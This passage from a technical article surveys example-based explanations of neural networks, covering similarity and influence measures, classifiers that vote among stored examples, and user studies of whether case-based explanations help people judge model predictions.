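This guarantee can be weak, as the constructed example shows. With the three stored examples as the corpus, the best mixture gives a weight of 0.998 to the nearest negative example and 0.002 to the positive one. The residual is only 0.20 in an embedding where examples lie up to five units apart, but because ‖l‖ is 100, the mixture's score could differ from the selected instance's by up to 20. The actual difference is 19.9, since the mixture scores −9.9 and the instance scores 10. A display should therefore show the mixture's score next to the instance's, because readers can't tell from the residual alone that the two have opposite signs.

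The mixtures were much more accurate on real networks. Crabbé and colleagues tested them with a corpus of 100 patients for a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, and a corpus of 1,000 images for a network that classifies handwritten digits. For both networks, mixtures of about five examples accounted for almost all the variation in the embeddings and the scores. Simple averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate, and they got worse when they included more than a small number of neighbours, because every neighbour counted whether or not it was relevant. SimplEx can give irrelevant examples a weight of zero.

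Different mixtures can be equally accurate. Suppose the corpus contains h₁, h₂ and a third example h₃ exactly halfway between them. Then 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ and 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₃ are the same point. Both mixtures reproduce an instance at that point with zero residual, but h₂ has a weight of 0.25 in the first and 0 in the second. Redundant examples cause this, so the risk grows with the size of the corpus.

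The explanation also depends on the choice of corpus. Crabbé and colleagues trained the cancer network on American patients and used it on British ones, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. They describe a British patient whom the network misclassified. When the corpus was 1,000 American patients, everyone in the mixture resembled him and had been classified correctly, so a doctor using that corpus would have seen no reason to doubt the prediction. When the corpus was 1,000 British patients, the network had misclassified the most relevant one.

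None of the British patients were in the training data, so they cannot have caused the mistake, but they still exposed it. A mixture describes where an instance lies relative to a chosen group of people. It can be accurate, and useful to a doctor, even if it lists nothing that the network used to make its prediction.

### Three minimal tests

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that any similarity measure should pass before anyone uses it to explain predictions. The earlier comparisons of layers and distances used results from all three. The randomisation test requires the measure's ranking of training examples to be nearly unrelated to the ranking it gives with an untrained network. The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the label predicted for the selected instance, and the identical subclass test requires it to come from the same narrower class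 as that instance.

The subclass condition might matter, for example, in a network that sorts pictures into animals and vehicles. The network labels a cat "animal", and the explanation is that a similar image, of a frog, was also an animal. Many people would find this absurd, even though the labels match. Some would accept it because cats and frogs both have eyes, but Hanawa and colleagues argue that an explanation should not depend on the viewer supplying the right connection.

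They compared fourteen measures on six datasets of images, text and tables. Nine compare inputs or activations, and the other five compare gradients. An example's gradient has one number for each adjustable parameter in the model, showing how the model's loss (its error on that example) would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so training on either of two examples with similar gradients changes the parameters in similar ways. The selected instance has no known label, so its gradient is calculated as if the predicted label were correct.

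| Measure | What it compares | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance | last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Euclidean distance | all hidden layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine similarity | raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine similarity | last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
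| Cosine similarity | all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product | raw inputs | failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot product | last hidden layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product | all hidden layers | failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | gradients | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | gradients | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | gradients | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
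| Dot product | gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine similarity | gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, which did best on both class tests and passed the randomisation test. The influence function, the Fisher kernel and the dot product of gradients did badly because a few training examples with very long gradients ranked at the top for many different test inputs. Dot products of activations had a similar problem.

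Hanawa and colleagues explain the winner's success with a simple linear classifier, for which the measure splits into two factors:

cosine of gradients = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

Here x and x′ are the inputs, and r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the example's label. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and the network gives the selected instance probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It predicts "cat", so r = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training example labelled "cat" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has r′ = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and cos(r, r′) is 0.98. A training example labelled "dog" with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has r′ = (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and cos(r, r′) is −0.79. The cosine is often negative when the labels differ, but never when they match.

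The score of 0.996 on the identical class test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure uses the label, and a search on activations has no access to labels. The subclass result is better evidence. Hanawa and colleagues found that cos(r, r′) alone did no better than chance on that test, so the score of 0.753 must come from the rest of the gradient. The fairest comparison is with the cosine similarity of the last hidden layer, which also passed the randomisation test and scored 0.636.

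Meeting all three conditions would not show that similar examples are the reasons for a prediction. The randomisation test detects measures that do not depend on what the network has learned, but a list in random order would pass it too. Hanawa and colleagues say the two class tests assess plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to a user. They worry that people who see a seemingly illogical explanation will stop relying on a model that is right. The concern is reasonable, but a measure designed to satisfy it would return a cat for every predicted cat, so users would never learn when a dog was just as close. It could also exclude the frog when the frog is the accurate answer, which would be the case if the network had learned nothing that distinguishes cats from frogs. Hanawa and colleagues checked that their networks did distinguish the narrower classes.

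### Similarity and influence

None of these tests measures a training example's influence, which is how much the model's output changes when that example is removed. Measuring influence is the direct way to find out whether an example helped to produce a prediction. The most similar examples can have very little influence.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as θ times its floor area, with θ fitted to three houses by least squares. Two have an area of 1 and a price of 1, and the third has an area of 10 and a price of 20. The best fit is θ = 1.98, so the model predicts a price of 1.98 for a new house with an area of 1. The nearest neighbours of the new house are the two small houses, which have the same area. Refitting the model without one of them changes the prediction by only 0.01, but refitting it without the large house lowers the prediction to 1. The small houses would therefore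 seem convincing as an explanation, even though the large house causes the error.

Retraining a neural network once for every training example would take far too long. Koh and Liang proposed an approximation in 2017, the influence function, which they adapted from statistics. For a selected instance z and a training example z′,

influence ≈ ∇L(z) · H⁻¹∇L(z′).

The gradient ∇L(z′) describes how the training example pulls on the model's parameters. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far the parameters would move if the example were removed. Combining that movement with ∇L(z) gives the estimated change in the loss on the selected instance. A large positive value means the loss would rise without the example, so the example supported the prediction. However, Schoenegger and Roth cite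 several studies in which influence functions predicted the effects of retraining deep networks badly, particularly if training had stopped before the networks settled.

In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on influence functions and a gradient-based similarity measure. The two methods gave almost completely different results on handwritten digits.

| Test | Influence functions | Gradient similarity | Random ranking |
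|---|---|---|---|
| Top example has the predicted class | 0.107 | 0.979 | 0.100 |
| Mislabelled training examples rank high | 0.991 | 0.030 | 0.500 |
| Top example carries a planted mark | 0.000 | 0.977 | 0.030 |

For the mislabelling test, Yolcu and colleagues changed the labels of some training digits and ranked all the training digits by their total scores over the test set. Influence functions put nearly all the altered digits at the top, because a digit with a wrong label tends to have a high loss and therefore a long gradient, which gives it a large influence on the model. The similarity measure divides by the length of the training example's gradient. It put the altered digits at the bottom, which is much worse than a random ranking, although an analyst could still find them by starting from the end of the list.

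The planted-mark test is the most revealing of the three because the experimenters knew the reason for the predictions. They added the same mark to some training images of one class so that the network would associate it with that class. They then added the mark to test images of other classes and kept those that the network assigned to the marked class. The top training example carried the mark in 97.7% of cases when examples were ranked by similarity and in none when they were ranked by influence.

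A likely explanation is that the marked images made each other redundant. There were roughly 1,800 of them, about 3% of the training set. Together they taught the network to respond to the mark, but removing any one would have left about 1,799 others with the same effect. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one example, so they can give a low score to every member of a group that caused the prediction, including the similar examples here.

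These results may exaggerate the contrast. To save time, Yolcu and colleagues calculated influence only for the network's final layer, and even then one explanation took about 13 minutes. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a larger network, the top example by influence had the predicted class 83.5% of the time, close to the 86.8% for an approximate version of gradient similarity. Yolcu and colleagues suspect that influence did worse on the digits because that network's final layer was small. Influence functions again never found the planted mark, but only 72 test photographs were usable.

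An analyst who wants to claim that the neighbours caused a prediction should therefore remove them as a group. She can delete the ten nearest training examples, retrain the network, and compare its new prediction with those of networks retrained without ten random examples of the same class. She needs to repeat this several times, because retraining alone can change a prediction. If removing the neighbours makes no difference, she can try a larger group, such as every training image with the feature she thinks the neighbours share.

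### Choosing a small set of examples

A person can look at five or ten examples, not thousands, so a ranking has to become a short list. The obvious choice is to take the top of the ranking, but the highest-ranked examples may all make the same point. Schoenegger and Roth tested this choice on language models in January 2026. Their selection relevance score measures how well a few training documents can jointly rebuild the gradient of the output in question. Like SimplEx, it uses a mixture with no negative weights and a total weight of 1, but it mixes gradients instead of embeddings. The score is

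10 log₁₀(‖G‖² / ‖G − Ĝ‖²) decibels,

where G is the gradient to be explained and Ĝ is the mixture, with both squared lengths averaged over many cases. A score of 0 means the mixture does no better than a list of zeros, and a negative score means it does worse.

They trained three small models on a public collection of instructions and answers: OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters each, and Qwen 2.5, with half a billion. For 1,000 test cases, they ranked about 86,600 training documents in three ways and selected sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25. One ranking approximates influence functions, another compares gradients, and the third uses BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with the test case.

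Sets of the ten documents ranked highest by the two gradient-based methods scored about −22.9 and −22.3 decibels, while random sets of ten scored −2.6. For these methods, sets of the ten least influential documents did best, at −0.1. The ten documents with the most words in common scored 22.2. Whether the highest-ranked documents make the best small set therefore depends on how they are ranked, and when ranked by estimated influence they were among the worst choices.

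Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the least influential documents do well because removing them would disturb the original prediction least. A simpler explanation may be that their gradients are short. The weights must add up to 1, so the mixture cannot shrink a long gradient. A single document whose gradient is at right angles to G and 14 times as long would score −22.9, while one at right angles and only 0.18 times as long would score −0.1. The second scores better only because it adds less error. Neither has anything to do with the test case, so a score just below zero does not show that the documents are relevant.

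To check the score, they trained each model for one more step on the selected documents and measured whether this made its original output more likely than a step on random documents did. The score's correlation with this result was negligible (0.09) over the whole range of scores, but 0.58 among sets that scored above zero. The score seems to help rank good sets but provide little information about bad ones.

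Choosing documents for coverage as well as rank improved the short lists. A program adds one document at a time, favouring those that represent parts of the top 100 not yet covered. For one test case, the five most influential documents included several with nearly identical prompts, of which the coverage method kept only one or two. The method raised the average score of the gradient-based sets by a few decibels, still far below random, and that of the word-overlap sets from 22.2 to as much as 30.0.

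Schoenegger and Roth conclude that influence and similarity are poorly aligned, partly because a model can also learn to produce an output from contrasting or otherwise dissimilar documents. But the best lists in their study came from ranking documents by word overlap, which doesn't involve the model. The order would be the same for an untrained network, so this method would fail the randomisation test. They acknowledge that the documents it found may have had little or no influence during training.

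## Classifiers that decide from their nearest examples

A k-NN search on an ordinary network finds examples that may have had nothing to do with the prediction. One way around this is to change the classifier. In ŷ = g(f(x)), the designer keeps f, which produces the embedding, and replaces the readout g with a vote among stored examples. The examples in the display are then the ones that produced the label. The score for each class c is

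score(c) = Σ wᵢ [yᵢ = c],

where wᵢ is the weight of stored example i, yᵢ is its recorded label, and the bracket is 1 if that label is c and 0 otherwise. The class with the highest score wins. In a plain vote among ten neighbours, each neighbour has a weight of 0.1 and every other example has a weight of 0, so six cats and four dogs give "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4.

### What the guarantee covers

Anyone with the list of labels and weights can check the prediction by adding up the weights for each label, and can also work out how changing a label would affect it. If two of the six cats turned out to be mislabelled dogs, "dog" would win the vote by six to four. So the guarantee covers which examples counted, how much each one counted, and how a different label on any of them would have affected the result.

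A list of the nearest examples doesn't explain why they were close. The embedding still comes from a deep network, and Card and colleagues concede that it remains difficult to explain why their own voting classifier gives the training examples the weights it does. Suppose a hospital's scanner prints a small mark on most malignant scans, and the network learns to place marked scans together. A benign scan with the mark could land among the malignant ones, and the classifier would list ten malignant neighbours with a weight of 0.1 each. The list would describe the vote correctly, but a doctor would have to notice the mark herself.

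An example can also affect the prediction without voting, because the whole training set shaped the embedding. Removing an example from the vote is therefore a much smaller change than removing it from training.

### A vote on top of a finished network

The least disruptive designs keep the trained network and discard only its last step. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) describe one such design, EBE-DNN, in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet18, a small version of the image classifier in the basketball example, and froze it. For each test image, they found the k nearest training images by cosine similarity at one layer and gave each an equal vote on the class. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 convolutional layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

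On MNIST, the vote was more accurate than ResNet18 at almost every layer, and on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the middle layers did best. On CIFAR-10, the vote roughly matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15, where the neighbours included images from several other classes. The number of neighbours, k, mattered far less than the layer. Dong and colleagues suggest using ten, so each prediction is based on ten images. They compared the layers on the test images, so the best layer's result probably overstates its accuracy a little.

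Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with a cat and a car, using layer 14. Most of the cat's neighbours have white fur around the mouth or chest, and six of the car's neighbours are blue like the car. They infer that the model relied on facial structure and, to a lesser degree, on colour, but the vote contains only labels and weights, so it doesn't support this. They also think the neighbours give some insight into how ResNet18 classifies images. But a vote at layer 14 bypasses everything ResNet18 does after that layer, so the neighbours can give insight into the first 14 layers at most.

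Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, are more careful about this. They "wrap" a trained language model in a simpler classifier that works on the embeddings from its second-to-last layer, and they say plainly that the explanations are faithful to the wrapper, not to the original network. They tried three wrappers:

- k-NN takes a vote among the nearest training examples.
- A decision tree sorts the training examples into small groups by a series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers in the embedding. A new input gets the majority label of the group it falls into.
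- L-means divides the training examples into as many clusters as there are classes and gives a new input the label of the cluster whose average is nearest.

They used two datasets, ToxiGen and e-SNLI. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements that people have rated for toxicity. The e-SNLI dataset has 569,033 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

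| Dataset | Network | Accuracy of network | k-NN | Decision tree | L-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | BART | 80.85% | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| ToxiGen | DeBERTa | 82.77% | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Flan-T5 | 81.38% | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| e-SNLI | BART | 90.28% | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| e-SNLI | DeBERTa | 91.75% | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| e-SNLI | Flan-T5 | 90.85% | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

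Replacing the readout reduced accuracy very little, because training has already separated the classes in the second-to-last layer, and almost any sensible classifier can then tell them apart.

The number of examples behind a prediction varies widely. k-NN uses k examples, and a decision tree uses all the training examples in the same leaf. Su and colleagues describe L-means as reducing the training set to two or three examples, but these are averages of the embeddings in whole clusters, computed from thousands of real examples. A reader can't inspect such an average as they could a real example.

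Su and colleagues also searched for a set of training examples whose removal would change a given prediction, so that a person could contest a decision by challenging the data behind it. For k-NN they always found one. The median size was 211 statements on ToxiGen and about 78 sentence pairs on e-SNLI. These sets are larger than the number of neighbours that vote because the next-nearest example replaces each one removed and usually has the same label. For L-means, the medians were 6,377 and 140,523. But they removed examples only from the wrapper and kept the embeddings the network had learned from the full training set. If someone shows that 211 statements were wrongly labelled, we can predict from the experiment how the vote would change, but a network retrained without them might behave differently.

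If a vote uses many examples, a designer may want to display only a few. Su and colleagues point out that those few can contradict the prediction. Suppose 25 neighbours vote 13 to 12 for "cat", but four of the nearest five are dogs. A viewer who sees only those five will think the classifier made a mistake. They suggest choosing the closest examples whose majority label matches the prediction. This makes the display look coherent but hides how narrow the vote was, much as searching only the predicted class did in the basketball example. Showing the vote count beside the five images would be more honest.

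### Training the network for the vote

An embedding trained for an ordinary readout is not necessarily the best one for a vote. The classifier that Card and colleagues published in 2019, the deep weighted averaging classifier, drops the readout before training starts. All the training examples vote, with weights that shrink quickly with distance:

P(c | x) = Σ [yᵢ = c] exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²) / Σ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²),

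where h is the embedding of the input x and hᵢ is the embedding of training example i. Both sums run over the whole training set. That would be too slow during training, so the algorithm predicts each example from the others in a small random batch and adjusts the embedding to make those predictions more accurate. Training took about 50% longer.

In the small dataset used earlier, three cats are at distance 1 from the selected instance, and two dogs are at distances 2.24 and 6.71. Each cat has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.368. The nearer dog has a weight of exp(−5), or 0.007, and the other dog has a weight near zero. The probability of "cat" is 1.104/1.110, or 0.994.

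Distant examples can still determine the prediction if there are enough of them. The total weight of 164 dogs at distance 2.24 would slightly exceed that of the three cats, so the classifier would predict "dog" even though the three nearest examples were all cats. Card and colleagues measured how often a short list would mislead. A vote among the five nearest examples agreed with the full vote 98% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84% on the Stack Overflow question titles and 77% on forest cover. On forest cover, using 100 examples raised agreement only to 83%. The complete explanation is always exact, but for some datasets it is much too long to read.

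Card and colleagues compared their classifier with an ordinary softmax network of the same size on nine tabular, image and text datasets. On eight of them, the accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On the ninth, forest cover, their classifier scored 76.0% and the softmax network 77.4%. The designer can also choose the number of dimensions in the embedding. If there are only two, every example can be plotted exactly, without the distortion that t-SNE introduces. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was slightly lower with two dimensions.

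NN-kNN replaces still more of the usual machinery. In Ye, Leake and colleagues, in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, a paper for the 2025 IJCAI conference, the network learns which features matter in the distance, how far each stored example's influence reaches, and how much that example counts. It classifies an input in four steps:

1. Compare the input with a stored example feature by feature, multiply each difference by a learned weight, and add up the results to get a distance D.
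2. Compute the example's activation, σ((8/B)(b − D) − 4), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), b is the example's own learned radius and B is the radius that every example had before training.
3. Multiply the activation by the example's learned weight and add the result to the score of its class.
4. Repeat for the other stored examples and predict the class with the highest score.

If b is still equal to B, an example identical to the input has an activation of 0.98, one at half the radius has 0.5, and one at the full radius has 0.02. This solves a problem with fixed k, which gave the blurred lorry ten nearest neighbours even though it was far from every example. In NN-kNN the lorry would barely activate any example, and a display of the activations would show that.

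The learned feature weights partly explain why two examples count as close. Ye and colleagues tested this on artificial points with two coordinates, x and y. The two classes alternated in stripes, along x where x was below 100 and along y elsewhere. An ordinary network scored 67.3%, and NN-kNN scored up to 93.2%. NN-kNN had learned one set of weights that ignored x and another that ignored y, so an analyst could see which coordinate had mattered for each stored example. This advantage mostly disappears with photographs, because the features are 128 unnamed outputs of a convolutional network.

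To save memory, Ye and colleagues compared each input with a sample of 500 stored examples, drawn evenly from the classes. NN-kNN then scored slightly lower than an ordinary network with the same early layers. It reached 68.8% against 68.9% on CIFAR-10, 86.7% against 87.5% on photographed house numbers, 36.8% against 37.6% on film reviews with five grades of sentiment, and 76.3% against 77.6% on a version with two grades. These networks were small, and Card and colleagues' ordinary network reached 89.8% on CIFAR-10, so the results don't show that NN-kNN can match a strong classifier. Ye and colleagues also stopped training each model when its accuracy on the test data stopped improving, so all their figures are somewhat optimistic.

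As many as 500 examples can contribute to one prediction, and the few with the highest activations don't always account for it. NN-kNN correctly labelled the sentence "I loved looking at this movie" as positive. The most active example, "I loved this film", was labelled "very positive", and the next was a sarcastic sentence labelled negative. Neither had the predicted label, so the prediction must have come from less active examples.

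### Networks that point to a training example

The single-branch network in *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis, 2025) uses no distance measure. It has one output for every training example and predicts the label of the example with the highest score, or the majority label of the top five if the designer chooses that option. For MNIST, the network needs 60,000 outputs, and the last layer alone has about 123 million weights.

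If the network learns only to recognise each training image as itself, it memorises the images and classifies new ones badly. Kayyam and colleagues therefore changed the target in some training steps to a random image of the same class. They also built a two-branch version, in which one branch predicts the class as usual and the other picks a training example from that class. The table gives accuracy on test images, counting only the top-scoring example for the single-branch networks.

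| Dataset | Single branch, own image always the target | Single branch, random target half the time | Two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84.6% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.6% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 65.1% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% | 17.0% | 37.1% |
| Stanford Dogs | 8.4% | 9.3% | 82.6% |

The two-branch network is much more accurate, but its examples don't produce the prediction. The class branch predicts the class first, and the other branch can only select an example that matches it. Kayyam and colleagues describe provenance networks in general as linking each prediction to its supporting training examples, but that description fits only the single-branch version.

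Even there, the guarantee is weaker than in a k-NN vote, because the network never compares the input with the training image. It learns weights for that image's output, and these may have little to do with how the two images resemble each other, especially if half the training targets were random members of the class.

Prototype networks also make comparisons part of the prediction, but they compare the input with learned points instead of stored examples. In a 2018 design by Li and colleagues, which inspired NN-kNN, one layer of the network holds the embeddings of several prototypes, and the classifier decides by how close the input is to each. A decoder turns each prototype into an image for people to look at, but training can move a prototype anywhere in the embedding space, so the image may match no real example. A 2022 design for text by Das and colleagues instead shows the training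 examples closest to each prototype. If those are some distance from the prototype, the viewer is looking at something the classifier didn't use. But a few prototypes can serve for every prediction, which makes the model as a whole easier to survey.

### How often the substitute disagrees with the network

When a wrapper gives a different label from the network it wraps, its examples explain a decision that the network did not make. This can happen even when their accuracies are similar, because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. The papers' main results compare accuracies, which set only loose limits on the rate of disagreement. Whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. It also can't be lower than the difference between those error rates.

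| Substitute | Dataset | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of substitute | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN wrapper on DeBERTa | ToxiGen | 82.8% | 83.7% | 1.0% to 33.5% |
| k-NN wrapper on DeBERTa | e-SNLI | 91.8% | 91.0% | 0.8% to 17.3% |
| Deep weighted averaging | CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 0.1% to 20.5% |
| NN-kNN | CIFAR-10 | 68.9% | 68.8% | 0.1% to 62.3% |

Su and colleagues' other figures narrow the range of possible disagreement on ToxiGen, where about a quarter of the statements are toxic. DeBERTa caught 73.9% of the toxic statements, and 70.5% of the statements it flagged were toxic. The k-NN wrapper caught 68.3%, and 75.5% of those it flagged were toxic. In 1,000 statements, DeBERTa would flag about 262 and the wrapper about 226, so they must disagree on at least 36, or 3.6%. The same calculation gives at least 5.8% for the decision tree, although its accuracy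 is only 0.2 points below DeBERTa's. Both wrappers missed more toxic statements than DeBERTa, which a moderator might care about more than overall accuracy.

The true rate may be higher. In the image tests described earlier, the neighbours' label differed from the network's prediction about 12% of the time in Yadav and Chaudhuri's study and 15% in Kenny and Keane's. These cases probably include many of the ambiguous inputs for which people most want an explanation.

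Su and colleagues also wrapped four large language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, without training them for the tasks. The wrappers were far more accurate than the models' own answers, which is a good reason to use them. But with such a large improvement, a wrapper and its model must often disagree, so the wrapper's examples don't reliably explain the answer the model would have given.

Disagreement with the ordinary network used for comparison matters less for deep weighted averaging and for NN-kNN trained from scratch. Neither shares its trained weights with that network, so neither can be presented as an explanation of it. They are alternatives that an organisation can deploy instead.

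A k-NN vote and the network may also give the same label while relying on different features. In the toy embeddings used earlier, the readout ignored one of the two coordinates, but a vote by Euclidean distance would depend on both. An organisation that keeps its network can still run a k-NN vote beside it and send the cases where they disagree to a person. This uses the vote as a check on the network's label, rather than as an explanation of it.

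### Built-in attribution and an untouched model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, attributes the weakness of post-hoc methods to standard training and lists properties that designers should build in instead. The quantities named in an explanation should be part of the computation. They should predict what happens when someone changes them, and the changes should be of a kind that occurred in training. People should be able to describe the quantities accurately, and the quantities together should account for most of the output.

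A k-NN vote does well on the first two of these. It decides by adding up the neighbours' weights for each class, and relabelling a neighbour has exactly the effect that the arithmetic predicts. It does worse on accurate description, because nobody can say in words what it means for an image to be near these ten images.

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model designed for interpretability, to meet the requirements. Its final step adds up contributions from thousands of named concepts, a large set of unnamed ones and a remainder, so an analyst can see how much each concept added to a word's score. Its treatment of training examples is much less ambitious. It finds them by nearest-neighbour search. The paper requires only that the model represent them as similar to its output, and it explicitly does not claim that they caused that output. It argues that this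 similarity is meaningful if the search uses the same encoder that feeds the prediction. However, the searchable index of 11 billion text passages holds embeddings from a separate, smaller model that labelled the passages with concepts, which seems not to meet that condition.

The paper also warns that two equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations for the same input. It proposes fixing the list of concepts before training. Voting classifiers have no equivalent remedy, because retraining produces a new embedding and possibly new neighbours. Each set of neighbours would be a correct account of its own model, but a patient might reasonably wonder why her ten comparable cases changed after a software update.

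Defenders of post-hoc comparison mainly reply that it preserves accuracy. It changes no predictions, so a hospital that has spent years validating a classifier keeps the error rates it measured. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Because the computing power differed, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to interpretability. In the company's smaller experiments, which matched computing power, the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. These are the company's own results, and they concern concepts, not voting classifiers. The evidence that voting classifiers lose little or no accuracy comes mostly from small images, short texts and tables.

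For an organisation that has yet to choose a classifier, there is a stronger case for a voting classifier if it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the alternatives, at the same rate. The organisation gives up little and gains an explanation that anyone can check. But a voting classifier's nearest examples don't explain a decision that another model has already made. If an ordinary neural network refused someone a loan last month, and a k-NN classifier would also have refused her, the k-NN classifier's nearest examples explain only its own refusal.

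## Whether examples help people understand a model

Researchers who test explanations on people have measured four outcomes: whether people like the explanation, can predict the model's output, notice its errors, and make better decisions with its help. Success at one is poor evidence of success at another, since an explanation that people like can also persuade them to accept a wrong answer. For example, a doctor who has seen ten similar tumours may find them convincing and still be no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

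### Liking the explanation

In 2018 Binns and colleagues asked people to judge automated decisions that refused someone a cheap insurance rate or a loan. Each decision came with one of four kinds of explanation. Case-based explanations described a similar past customer, such as a 38-year-old who had an accident the following year. Sensitivity explanations named changes to the applicant's details that would have altered the decision. The other two kinds listed how strongly each detail counted, or gave statistics for groups of customers. According to Dodge, people consistently rated case-based explanations as less appropriate than sensitivity explanations, and the process behind them as less fair. Case-based explanations sometimes rated worse than the other two kinds as well. These differences appeared mainly when the same person saw several kinds of explanation.

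In 2019, Dodge and four colleagues also found case-based explanations the least fair of the four kinds, using a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Their case-based explanations gave the number of people in the training set who were identical to the defendant and how many of them had reoffended, for instance six out of ten. One participant objected that a defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted label, so the explanation contradicted the prediction.

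A low rating seems the right response to so little evidence. The participant who complained had learned from the explanation that the prediction had little support, yet the low rating counts as a failure on a fairness questionnaire.

Other studies have found that people like cases. In 2003, Cunningham and colleagues showed people predictions about whether drinkers were over the legal alcohol limit. People found the predictions much more convincing when they were explained with a similar case than with a rule. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, used the same task with 89 people, most with a scientific or technical background. They presented the most similar past case in four ways: alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with a written comparison, or beside the most similar case with the opposite outcome.

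None of the four versions got poor ratings, but the one with the opposite case scored lowest on how good and convincing the explanation was and on trust in the system's future decisions. It scored 0.3 to 0.4 points below the table on five-point scales. Gates and colleagues had expected the opposite case to help because it shows where the first case stops applying. About half the predictions were wrong, and nobody told the participants which ones. Lower trust may therefore have been the more accurate reaction, and a designer who followed the ratings might remove the example that gave people a reason to doubt the predictions.

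### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) sorts 51 studies with clinicians by six outcomes, none of which is whether clinicians can predict a model's output. The closest is understandability, which researchers often measure by asking clinicians how clear an explanation is. Such ratings can mislead, since 27 ophthalmologists in one of the studies often overestimated how well they understood what an AI system was showing them.

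Van der Waa and colleagues, whose results Dodge quotes, found that explaining a system's advice with rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but they reported no such gain for examples. They point out that both kinds of explanation give details about one decision and leave out the underlying rationale. This problem is especially serious for a list of neighbours, because a person who wants to predict the next output has to guess what makes two inputs close.

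Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built a display that lets doctors test such guesses. Their network classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal or as one of three abnormal rhythms (supraventricular ectopic, ventricular ectopic or fusion). The display finds the 50 training beats nearest to the input beat by Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer. A bar chart counts their labels, a row of coloured dots shows the beats in order of similarity, and a plot overlays the traces of any beats the user selects. The user can also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen any part of the input beat in an editor and see how the neighbours change.

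Eleven physicians and three medical students tried the editor, and ten of the 14 used it to test a hypothesis. One participant saw a beat whose neighbours were mostly ventricular ectopic, suspected this was because the beat was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would bring in normal neighbours. It did, and the participant became more confident that the beat was ventricular ectopic. But another participant had said that ventricular ectopic beats should have a broad spike, though the two may have meant different parts of the trace. Even so, a doctor can correctly work out a model's rule, and gain confidence from doing so, when the rule is medically wrong.

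Participants sometimes made changes that they expected to produce an abnormal beat, but the neighbours became more normal. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of abnormal beats in the training data, where 89.3% of beats were normal.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

For comparison, Suresh and colleagues built a more conventional display that showed the predicted class and its probability and highlighted the most important parts of the trace. They calculated importance with LIME, a popular post-hoc method. Every participant used this display and the neighbour display in random order, then the neighbour display with the editor. Each round had 12 beats, and the predictions for four of them were wrong. The table gives the average share of predictions that participants agreed with.

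| Display | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

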